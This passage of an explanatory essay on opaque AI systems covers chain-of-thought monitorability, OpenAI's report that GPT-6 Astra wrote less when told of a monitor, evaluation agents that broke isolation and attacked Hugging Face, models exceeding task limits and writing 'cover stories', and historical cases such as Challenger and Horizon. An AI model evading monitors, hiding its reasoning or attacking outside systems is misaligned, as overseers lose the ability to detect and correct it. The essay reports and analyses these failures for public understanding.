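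Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of models, have explained some of these small mechanisms well. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how an Anthropic model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A team at Anthropic found an internal pattern that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This counts as an explanation because it correctly predicts what a change will do. But the team got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. In autumn 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI still described the field as a source of valuable insights that had produced few practical ways to supervise models.

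When a researcher resigns, the company can lose what she knows about how the team trained the model, which tests the team trusts and which odd results it never followed up. This is much like what Naur's programmers knew, and a company can lose it in the same way. Her departure does not take away an explanation of the model, because nobody had one.

### Why researchers came to rely on the chain of thought

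In 2024 OpenAI introduced models that write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This made the models better at hard problems and gave people a record of the reasoning to read. Suppose an agent has to repair a program so that it passes a test, and it deletes the test instead. An engineer who sees only the deletion can't tell whether it was a mistake. If the agent first wrote that the test was too hard to pass and that nobody would miss it, the engineer has evidence that the deletion was deliberate.

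Pachocki's argument for trusting the chain of thought depends on how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI rewards the result and does not grade the reasoning, so a model gains nothing directly from hiding a bad idea there. Punishing suspicious reasoning might only teach the model to leave it out and still act the same way. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model mainly to avoid pressure to clean it up, and partly to stop rivals from copying it.

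One objection is that nobody has shown that the written reasoning fully matches the calculation. The Anthropic team also examined how its model added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It gave this explanation afterwards, so the example is weaker evidence against notes that a model writes as it works, but it does show that a model's account of itself can be fluent and wrong.

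Companies relied on the chain of thought anyway because they had little else. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. Monitorability is the degree to which people can tell what a model is doing and why, and a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The accompanying safety document, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has nearly thirty pages on monitorability. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models, as The Stack noted that day in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

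Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to test how well models could change their written reasoning on request. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. This ability is worrying because a model that can control its written reasoning could also mislead the people who read it.

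A model that has an ability may not use it unprompted. But in one evaluation, Astra wrote much less when OpenAI simply told it that a monitor was present. At the highest reasoning settings, some of its successful simulated attacks had no written reasoning.

OpenAI also reported that Astra produced about half as many serious warning flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI believes this means Astra behaves better, and that may well be true. But if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, a model whose reasoning is harder to read would also produce fewer of them.

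OpenAI describes good behaviour, or alignment, as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. But three days after the release, Pachocki wrote that being able to check whether alignment methods work is arguably even more important than the methods themselves. If so, OpenAI lost some of its ability to tell whether its main protection was working.

He gave several reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and trainers do have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve more problems without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied some of these causes and reported on 10 November that models will probably become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. It called its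 measures imperfect. (One of its researchers, Tomek Korbak, was among three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed around the start of October.) According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI then reported that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

A change of design may have contributed. A conventional model passes information through a fixed stack of layers, or stages of calculation, before writing each token. If a problem needs a longer chain of steps than the stack allows, the model has to carry its intermediate results forward in the text it writes, which people can read. In a design known as recurrent depth, information from a later layer returns to an earlier one, and the model uses the same layers again before it writes the next token. According to Understanding AI, a model that runs 100 layers twice might reason nearly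 as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory. It can also do more calculation between written tokens.

Shortly before the release, The Information reported that OpenAI had used such a technique in Astra. Pachocki called the report confused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026), but did not explain what was wrong with it. He said that Astra's depth of calculation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. On 9 September, Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) still treated the architecture as rumour, but Understanding AI later described recurrent depth as an established part of Astra.

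Astra can use at most the equivalent of twice as many layers as GPT-4, which is a modest change. Critics worry more about what later models will do with the same technique. In one independent test cited by Understanding AI, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing anything were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model solved 20% of such tasks, Astra would solve about 68%. Some of the difference is probably due to Astra being a more capable model overall, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

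### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, two months before Astra's release, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and should have had no contact with outside systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

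On 26 August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, although OpenAI thought it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents left a written record, but nobody acted on it in time, much as Knight Capital's staff had overlooked the e-mails about their router.

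Investigators could later explain much of what had happened, as they could at Three Mile Island. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, OpenAI had said that its models broke in to cheat on the evaluation. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also investigated. According to Infobae, its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the inquiry would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought.

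OpenAI did not predict the attack or stop the agents while it was happening. Pachocki later pointed out that the agents had kept to one boundary by not trying to manipulate people, but had broken others that OpenAI had taught them in different settings. Only some of their training had carried over, and OpenAI has no satisfactory theory it could have used to predict which parts would.

Later tests suggest that this is still a problem. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks and checked whether it would attack parties outside the task. Financial Express reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In many cases, it noted the task's limits in its reasoning and then exceeded them. It did this much less often when the testers said explicitly that anything not on a list was out of bounds. Developers can therefore reduce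 this behaviour with better instructions, but only if someone anticipates which instructions are needed.

The investigators in August could read what the agents had written. If later models write less or can better control what they write, investigators of the next incident may have to work from the agents' actions alone.

### Staff who doubt that the next models are safe to release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had become difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning altogether or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

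The insiders disagree about what to do. Some think researchers can solve the problem, although nobody has yet found a technical way to control the most advanced models. Others doubt this and want the companies to stop training new models entirely. They also debate whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

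The account has serious limits. Axios named none of its sources and published no transcripts or independent measurements. "Many" employees could mean a few dozen or several hundred. Some of the sources work outside the two companies. Worried employees are also probably more likely than contented ones to speak to a reporter.

Part of it fits what OpenAI has published. Astra wrote less when OpenAI told it about a monitor, and some simulated attacks involved no written reasoning. The claim about cover stories is harder to judge without seeing them, because a misleading explanation can also be unintentional, like the model's account of how it added 36 and 59.

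OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that releases might now come more slowly because of new safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage and had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed the sources' description of the models. Some employees also told Axios they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and IBTimes UK noted that the account included no response from executives to that charge.

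The episode is decent evidence for the first step in the supposed spiral, that opacity produces disagreement about risk. The people involved work at the same companies but disagree about whether anyone can make the models safe. The episode is not yet evidence that they will leave.

### Pachocki's proposed limits

Two days before the Axios account, Pachocki published an essay, "Perplexity and Intelligence", asking AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their models become. He proposed basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and other measurements.

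OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity. For a text of N tokens, it is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a text had only two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the score would be (0.693 + 1.386) / 2, or about 1.04. Better predictions give a lower score.

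Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the scores that OpenAI published from testing the models on internal code outside their training data. The middle column converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI's models could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
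| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Make good use of a chain of thought |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solve long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

A change of a few percentage points in its score can evidently come with a large change in what a model can do. OpenAI can measure the score, but it did not know in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and added that OpenAI might not be testing for them (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

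Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea. Pachocki thinks it is urgent because AI could start to produce a rush of fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, and he doubts work on monitoring would keep pace.

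The best argument for using perplexity comes from OpenAI's study of 10 November, which found that models with lower perplexity can reason better without writing anything down. Perplexity may therefore roughly indicate how quickly chain-of-thought monitoring is losing its value, as well as how capable a model is.

Perplexity is a poor guide to some kinds of progress, as Pachocki concedes. A model can improve greatly by learning to use a chain of thought without any change in its perplexity. According to thezvi, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. Companies also use different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Microsoft could publish a comparable score of 0.819 for one of its own models only because OpenAI had let it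 use the same test data and both companies divide text in the same way.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki's proposal also did not include a first limit or a date for it to take effect. Later that month, OpenAI added in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers who want to go past the first threshold should mainly have to show that they can monitor their models, but it did not specify how well they must monitor them.

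## Why warnings fail when nobody can prove the danger

The employees who told Axios they feared their companies' unreleased models could not prove that the models were dangerous, and the companies have not shown that the models are safe. When engineers object to a system nobody fully understands, usually neither side has proved its case, so the outcome depends largely on which side bears the burden of proof.

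### Who has to prove what

Suppose a company is about to launch a system and some of its engineers want to wait. Waiting means a loss of 1 unit and removes the danger, while a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000. If p is the chance of disaster, launching now means an average loss of 1,000 × p, so waiting is better whenever p is above 0.1%. But the engineers can only say that p lies between 0.01%, where the average loss from launching would be 0.1, and 5%, where it would be 50.

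The chance may be as low as 0.01% or as high as 5%, so neither the engineers nor their manager can prove whether it is above or below 0.1%. With the same evidence, the company launches if the engineers have to prove that the chance is above 0.1%, but waits if their manager has to prove that it is below.

One objection is that the manager doesn't need a rule about proof, because she can weigh the possibilities. Suppose she thinks the true chance is either 0.01% or 5%, and gives the higher figure a probability of w. Waiting is cheaper if

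w × 5% + (1 − w) × 0.01% > 0.1%

which is true whenever w is more than about 1.8%. So she should wait even if she is 98% sure that the engineers' worst figure is wrong.

This is a good argument for caution when waiting causes little loss, but if waiting caused a loss of 100 units, launching would be the better choice even at 5%. Engineers can also nearly always name a range that includes something alarming, and a company that stopped every time would never launch anything. Managers therefore have a legitimate reason to ask for evidence, but this becomes a problem when they ask for evidence that nobody could have.

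### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, later questioned the main participants.

Each booster was built from stacked segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint kept the hot gas inside. The engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber and make the rings seal too slowly. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, compared it to shoving a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. The forecast for launch time was 26 to 29°F (about −3 to −2°C). On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had got past the main ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it.

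The engineers also had test results. Their colleague Arnie Thompson had squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates slightly apart, much as a joint opens at launch. At 100°F the ring kept contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes.

When someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so, though he and Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how well the rings sprang back. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the leak in the cold had been much worse.

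Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said he was "appalled" but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might prevent NASA from launching until April.

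Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers decided to recommend launching. Back on the call, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The next morning a booster joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

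Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening had tried to show that it wasn't ready. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Under the usual rule, inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait. But Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission that the managers had called the temperature data inconclusive and therefore recommended a launch.

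The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have found the proof they were looking for. Five of the joints held on the day, so any proof that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

Some participants deny that the burden of proof moved. Brian Russell of Thiokol remembered the call as similar to an ordinary readiness review. NASA also had some evidence on its side. An O-ring had sealed at 30°F in a test with cold gas, although not in a real joint, and rings with large pieces cut out of them had still sealed. Thiokol's limit of 53°F was the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, and nobody had shown that the rings would fail below it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials said they had rejected the recommendation because the data "didn't hold together".

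Those are reasonable criticisms of Thiokol's argument, but they do not show that the launch was safe. The 24 successful flights Mulloy cited were weak evidence too. If every flight had a 5% chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still happen about 29% of the time (0.95²⁴). Also, none of those flights had taken place in such cold.

McDonald thought a rule already put the burden of proof on NASA. As he understood it, Thiokol had qualified the motor only for temperatures from 40 to 90°F. Mulloy replied that the lower limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because so much propellant would barely cool even after hours of extreme cold.

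The warning also failed because Marshall's managers treated the dispute as settled at their level, so the most senior launch officials never heard of Thiokol's objections. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the temperature limit. Such claims are common after a disaster, but the commission also thought a launch would have been highly unlikely in that case.

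### How O-ring damage became normal

By that evening, NASA and Thiokol had been accepting damaged O-rings for years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) called this the normalization of deviance, in which people in an organization gradually come to treat as normal what outsiders would consider unacceptable.

Before the Challenger disaster, engineers repeatedly found a sign of danger, acknowledged it officially, studied it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. At the next sign, they compared the damage with what they had accepted last time instead of with the original design. The standard could therefore slip a long way without anyone deciding to lower it. Hond (2025) notes in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the fixes also seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

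According to the Presidential Commission, the designers had expected hot gas to cause no erosion of the O-rings, but on the second flight a ring lost 0.053 inches. By March 1984 engineers had calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a test had shown that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal, so they judged the erosion acceptable. In April 1985 a ring in a different type of joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Engineers blamed an inadequate leak test and increased the test pressure.

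Mulloy then imposed a launch constraint, which meant that NASA had to resolve the problem or justify flying with it before each launch. He waived it for six flights in a row. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to mark the erosion problem as closed, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. Russell, who had drafted the request, said he did so "because I was asked to do it."

Vaughan argues that the launch was a mistake by people whose culture had made the risk look ordinary. She rejects the popular story that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, and told Times Higher Education that NASA had an "institutionalised process of normalising signals of danger". Even Boisjoly partly fits this account, since he had been comfortable with flights within the range of past experience.

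But Boisjoly and some of his colleagues still saw the danger. In July 1985 he warned Lund in a memorandum that Thiokol risked losing a flight. In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" Normalization explains quite well why Marshall's managers were so confident, but it explains less well why Thiokol recommended against the launch and then changed its mind within hours. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation to accommodate a major customer, which is compatible with much of what Vaughan found.

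### Whether a better chart would have stopped the launch

During the debate, managers compared the temperatures of the flights that had O-ring damage. These ranged from 53 to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. After the accident, the commission added the flights without damage:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

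If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones would have been 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the results.

Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that if Thiokol's engineers had made one good graph of damage against temperature, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". None of their 13 charts showed the relationship properly.

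Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that Tufte had blamed the engineers for failing to plot data they did not have. The engineers had asked for the temperatures of the earlier launches and never received them. Tufte's graph also combined several kinds of damage in one score. The engineers were mainly worried about gas getting past a ring that had not sealed, whereas a ring can erode a little and still hold. The graph also mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, which can differ a lot. At the January 1985 launch, the air was 64°F and the rings were 53°F.

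Boisjoly had an obvious interest in this dispute, but the point about the missing temperatures is strong. Tufte is probably right that the full flight history would have helped, because it answers the objection about the leak at 75°F. One leak in warm weather means much less when 17 of 20 warm flights had no damage. But AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* seems too confident that his slide would have eliminated all doubt. The graph shows only damage, and all four cold flights had come home safely. A manager who wanted proof that the motor would fail could have looked at it and asked for more data.

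Better evidence could have narrowed the range of plausible risks. But the commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed, so no chart available that night could have settled the question.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

English law decided who had to prove what in the Post Office Horizon case. The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually blamed the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting.

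Some Fujitsu staff knew that Horizon could produce false shortfalls. Richard Roll, who had worked in its support team in the early 2000s, told the High Court in 2019 that the team sometimes altered branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In 2006 another support specialist, Anne Chambers, wrote in an internal log that one bug had been around for years and affected a number of branches most weeks. Notes from a 2010 meeting between Fujitsu and Post Office staff about a different bug include a warning that publicity could damage confidence in Horizon and affect court cases.

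That October a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, testified for the prosecution at the trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster, and did not tell the jury about the second bug. The court sent her to prison. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that he had not understood the duties of an expert witness.

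Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament removed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless someone produces evidence that it does not. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Post Office had argued for the change and began its Horizon prosecutions the year it took effect.

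A subpostmaster could in theory rebut the presumption, but the evidence was in Fujitsu's records, and the Post Office did not disclose bugs it knew about. The barrister Paul Marshall argues that the presumption rests on the false beliefs that operators can usually see computer errors and usually cause them. Some presumption may be reasonable, since without one prosecutors might need an engineer to vouch for every phone record. But this one put the burden on the people least able to find out what had gone wrong.

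Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Howl's *Without professional standards in tech, an AI Post Office scandal is inevitable* gives a higher figure of over 900 prosecutions. The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon had been unreliable, and Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports 611 convictions quashed under that law and about £1.44 billion in compensation paid by the end of January 2026. Fujitsu had acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute but had paid nothing.

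The public inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of how the Post Office treated them. Computer Weekly's *Top 10 Post Office scandal stories of 2025* (2025) noted that a more substantial report was still to come. The government tracks the inquiry's recommendations on a public page, the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), updated in October 2026.

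The criminal investigation is much slower. Police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest by spring 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. They hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but warned that it could take up to five years longer without more money. The government consulted on the presumption in 2025, but it was still the law when Solicitors Journal called for urgent reform later that year.

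Fujitsu's engineers could explain some of Horizon's faults, whereas Thiokol's engineers did not fully understand the joint on Challenger. Horizon was opaque mainly to the subpostmasters and the courts, and a Fujitsu employee who spoke up could have supplied evidence that no defendant had.

### Why employees stay silent

By the end of 1985, Ebeling believed Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals, and he told his colleagues on the seal task force so. When the Rogers Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

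Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken offered a general explanation in *Organizational Silence* (2000), a theoretical paper with no new data. Managers often dislike bad news and assume that they know best. Employees notice this, conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, and see their colleagues drawing the same conclusion.

Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin then interviewed 40 employees in several industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these, 85% remembered at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. The most common reason was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, and about a quarter thought that speaking up would achieve nothing. The sample was small and not random, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The researchers also asked about concerns of any kind, not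 only safety.

Amy Edmondson studied what makes people more willing to speak up. She defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question. For *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company and interviewed and observed some of them. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to discuss errors and ask for help, and teams that did so tended to perform better. The study can't rule out that success made the teams feel safe.

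In an earlier study, Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital units and expected well-led teams to make fewer, but they had recorded more. She thought nurses in those units were less afraid to report errors, and an observer who did not know the error figures helped to confirm this. A company with few recorded safety concerns may therefore have a safe system, or it may have staff who are afraid to report problems.

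*Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011), which began with interviews with 190 employees of a multinational company, found that many people assumed they should not raise a problem without solid data or a solution. An engineer who can only say that an opaque system's chance of disaster is between 0.01% and 5% has neither.

Such an engineer also risks looking foolish. Even if the chance really is 5% and the company ignores the warning, nothing will go wrong 19 times out of 20, and colleagues may conclude that the alarm was false. Confidential reporting systems and legal protection can make speaking up less risky, but they do not supply the missing data. Boisjoly and Thompson spoke up repeatedly and still lost the argument, so silence is not always the problem.

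### Making the company prove safety

Some industries deal with this by making the company argue that its system is safe. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988 and 167 people died, Britain began requiring offshore operators to submit a safety case to the regulator. In the example of the uncertain engineers, the company would have to show that the chance of disaster is below 0.1%, and wait if it could not. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have a history of using such cases, but that the debate about applying them to frontier AI is still new.

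OpenAI's safety cases rest partly on monitorability, so the decline it reported in September 2026 weakens the safety case for GPT-6 Astra unless other evidence has improved enough to make up for it.

OpenAI has sometimes accepted that it should wait. In August it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But it decided itself when the safeguards were good enough, which is a much weaker check than having to persuade a regulator.

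Requiring a safety case can also fail if people treat it as paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the safety case, which was supposed to show that the aircraft was safe, had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

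A deeper objection is that nobody can write a sound safety case for a system nobody understands. One reply is that a safety case does not always require a full explanation of the system. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) suggests a developer could argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that outside controls would prevent one. A company can test either claim without knowing why the model behaves as it does. But the first claim gets harder to support as models improve, and outside controls can fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents escaped their supposed isolation in their attack on Hugging Face.

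Another reply is to accept the objection and conclude that the company should not deploy such a system yet. That is consistent, but it could mean giving up large benefits for years because of a danger that turns out to be small. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how the lost benefits compare with the harm it might prevent, as it did for the manager who had to decide whether to wait.

A company that relies on testing alone needs about 3,000 independent trials without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance of disaster per use is below 0.1%, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 5%. NASA had 24 flights. An AI company can run 3,000 tests in an afternoon, but they count only if the model behaves in tests as it will in use. The company can't simply assume this, because Astra wrote less of its reasoning when OpenAI told it about a monitor.

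## Who has resigned from AI companies, and the reasons they gave

The Thiokol engineers who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger were still at the company when the shuttle broke apart. Some AI researchers with comparable worries have resigned, and many of them have published their reasons. Other people have left AI companies over advertising or military contracts, or to start their own companies, though commentators often cite the resignations as evidence that nobody understands the most advanced models.

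These are some of the best-known departures, not counting people whom a company dismissed. The reasons are the ones people gave in public.

| Person | Role | Company | Date | Stated reason | Destination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei and colleagues | Vice president of research and other senior staff | OpenAI | 2020–21 | Wanted to pursue their own approach to safe AI | Founded Anthropic |
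| William Saunders | Safety researcher | OpenAI | Feb 2024 | Nobody knew how the models worked inside, and products came before safety | None announced |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | OpenAI | Apr 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would handle superhuman AI responsibly | AI Futures Project |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | OpenAI | May 2024 | A project that mattered to him personally | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
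| Jan Leike | Co-leader of the Superalignment team | OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had lost out to products | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Co-founder | OpenAI | Aug 2024 | More hands-on work on alignment | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | OpenAI | Oct 2024 | Independence and freedom to publish | Non-profit policy research |
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research | Anthropic | Feb 2026 | Pressure to set values aside | Poetry |
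| Zoë Hitzig | Researcher | OpenAI | Feb 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | None announced |
| Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba | Co-founders | xAI | Feb 2026 | A new stage in their careers | None announced |
| Alex Turner | Safety researcher | Google DeepMind | June 2026 | A classified military contract | None announced |
| Josh Engels | Safety researcher | Google DeepMind | Aug 2026 | Nobody knows how to make self-improving AI safe | METR |
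| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher | Anthropic | Sept 2026 | A reckless race to build self-improving AI | Left the industry |
| Bilal Chughtai | Safety researcher | Google DeepMind | Sept 2026 (announced) | Poor understanding of alignment, and too little time | Helping others work on AI risk |
| Andreas Kirsch | Researcher | Google DeepMind | Oct 2026 | Weak oversight of military uses | None announced |
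| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer | Google DeepMind | Oct 2026 | Military uses | None announced |
| Vie McCoy | Researcher | OpenAI | Late 2026 | Work at OpenAI was not preventing a loss of human power | Coevolution, a new campaign |

### OpenAI's losses up to 2024

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. He later said the group was convinced that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that computing power alone would not make them safe. He has denied that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He thinks it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when you could pursue your own.

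The founders therefore left because they wanted to build poorly understood models under different management, not because they thought such models were too dangerous to build. *The Singularity Paradox*, a commentary on the industry, describes this kind of exit as part of the problem, because people keep founding AI companies to stop some other company from winning.

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Leike led it, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men resigned in May 2024.

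Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He thought nobody yet knew how to control very capable AI, but his complaint was that OpenAI was doing too little about it. Within weeks he was doing similar work at Anthropic, which also builds such systems, so the unsolved problem alone evidently did not deter him from working for an AI developer.

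Sutskever's reasons for leaving are less clear. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* attributes his resignation to disagreements over safety research, but that is NDTV's description. In his farewell message, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. He had also voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive six months earlier and then regretted it, which might by itself explain why he left.

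Kokotajlo had resigned in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to manage superhuman AI. Others were on better terms with the company. Schulman said he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research. Brundage, who left in October, wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier AI company was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. He added that OpenAI's leaders would hardly dispute this, and that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a separate question. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that OpenAI offered to support his work outside the company. Obsolete also suggests that OpenAI's plans to become a for-profit company may have influenced when he left, though Brundage did not say so.

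### What happened to the safety teams

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team within days of its leaders' resignations. The company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research, and it put Schulman in charge of alignment. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

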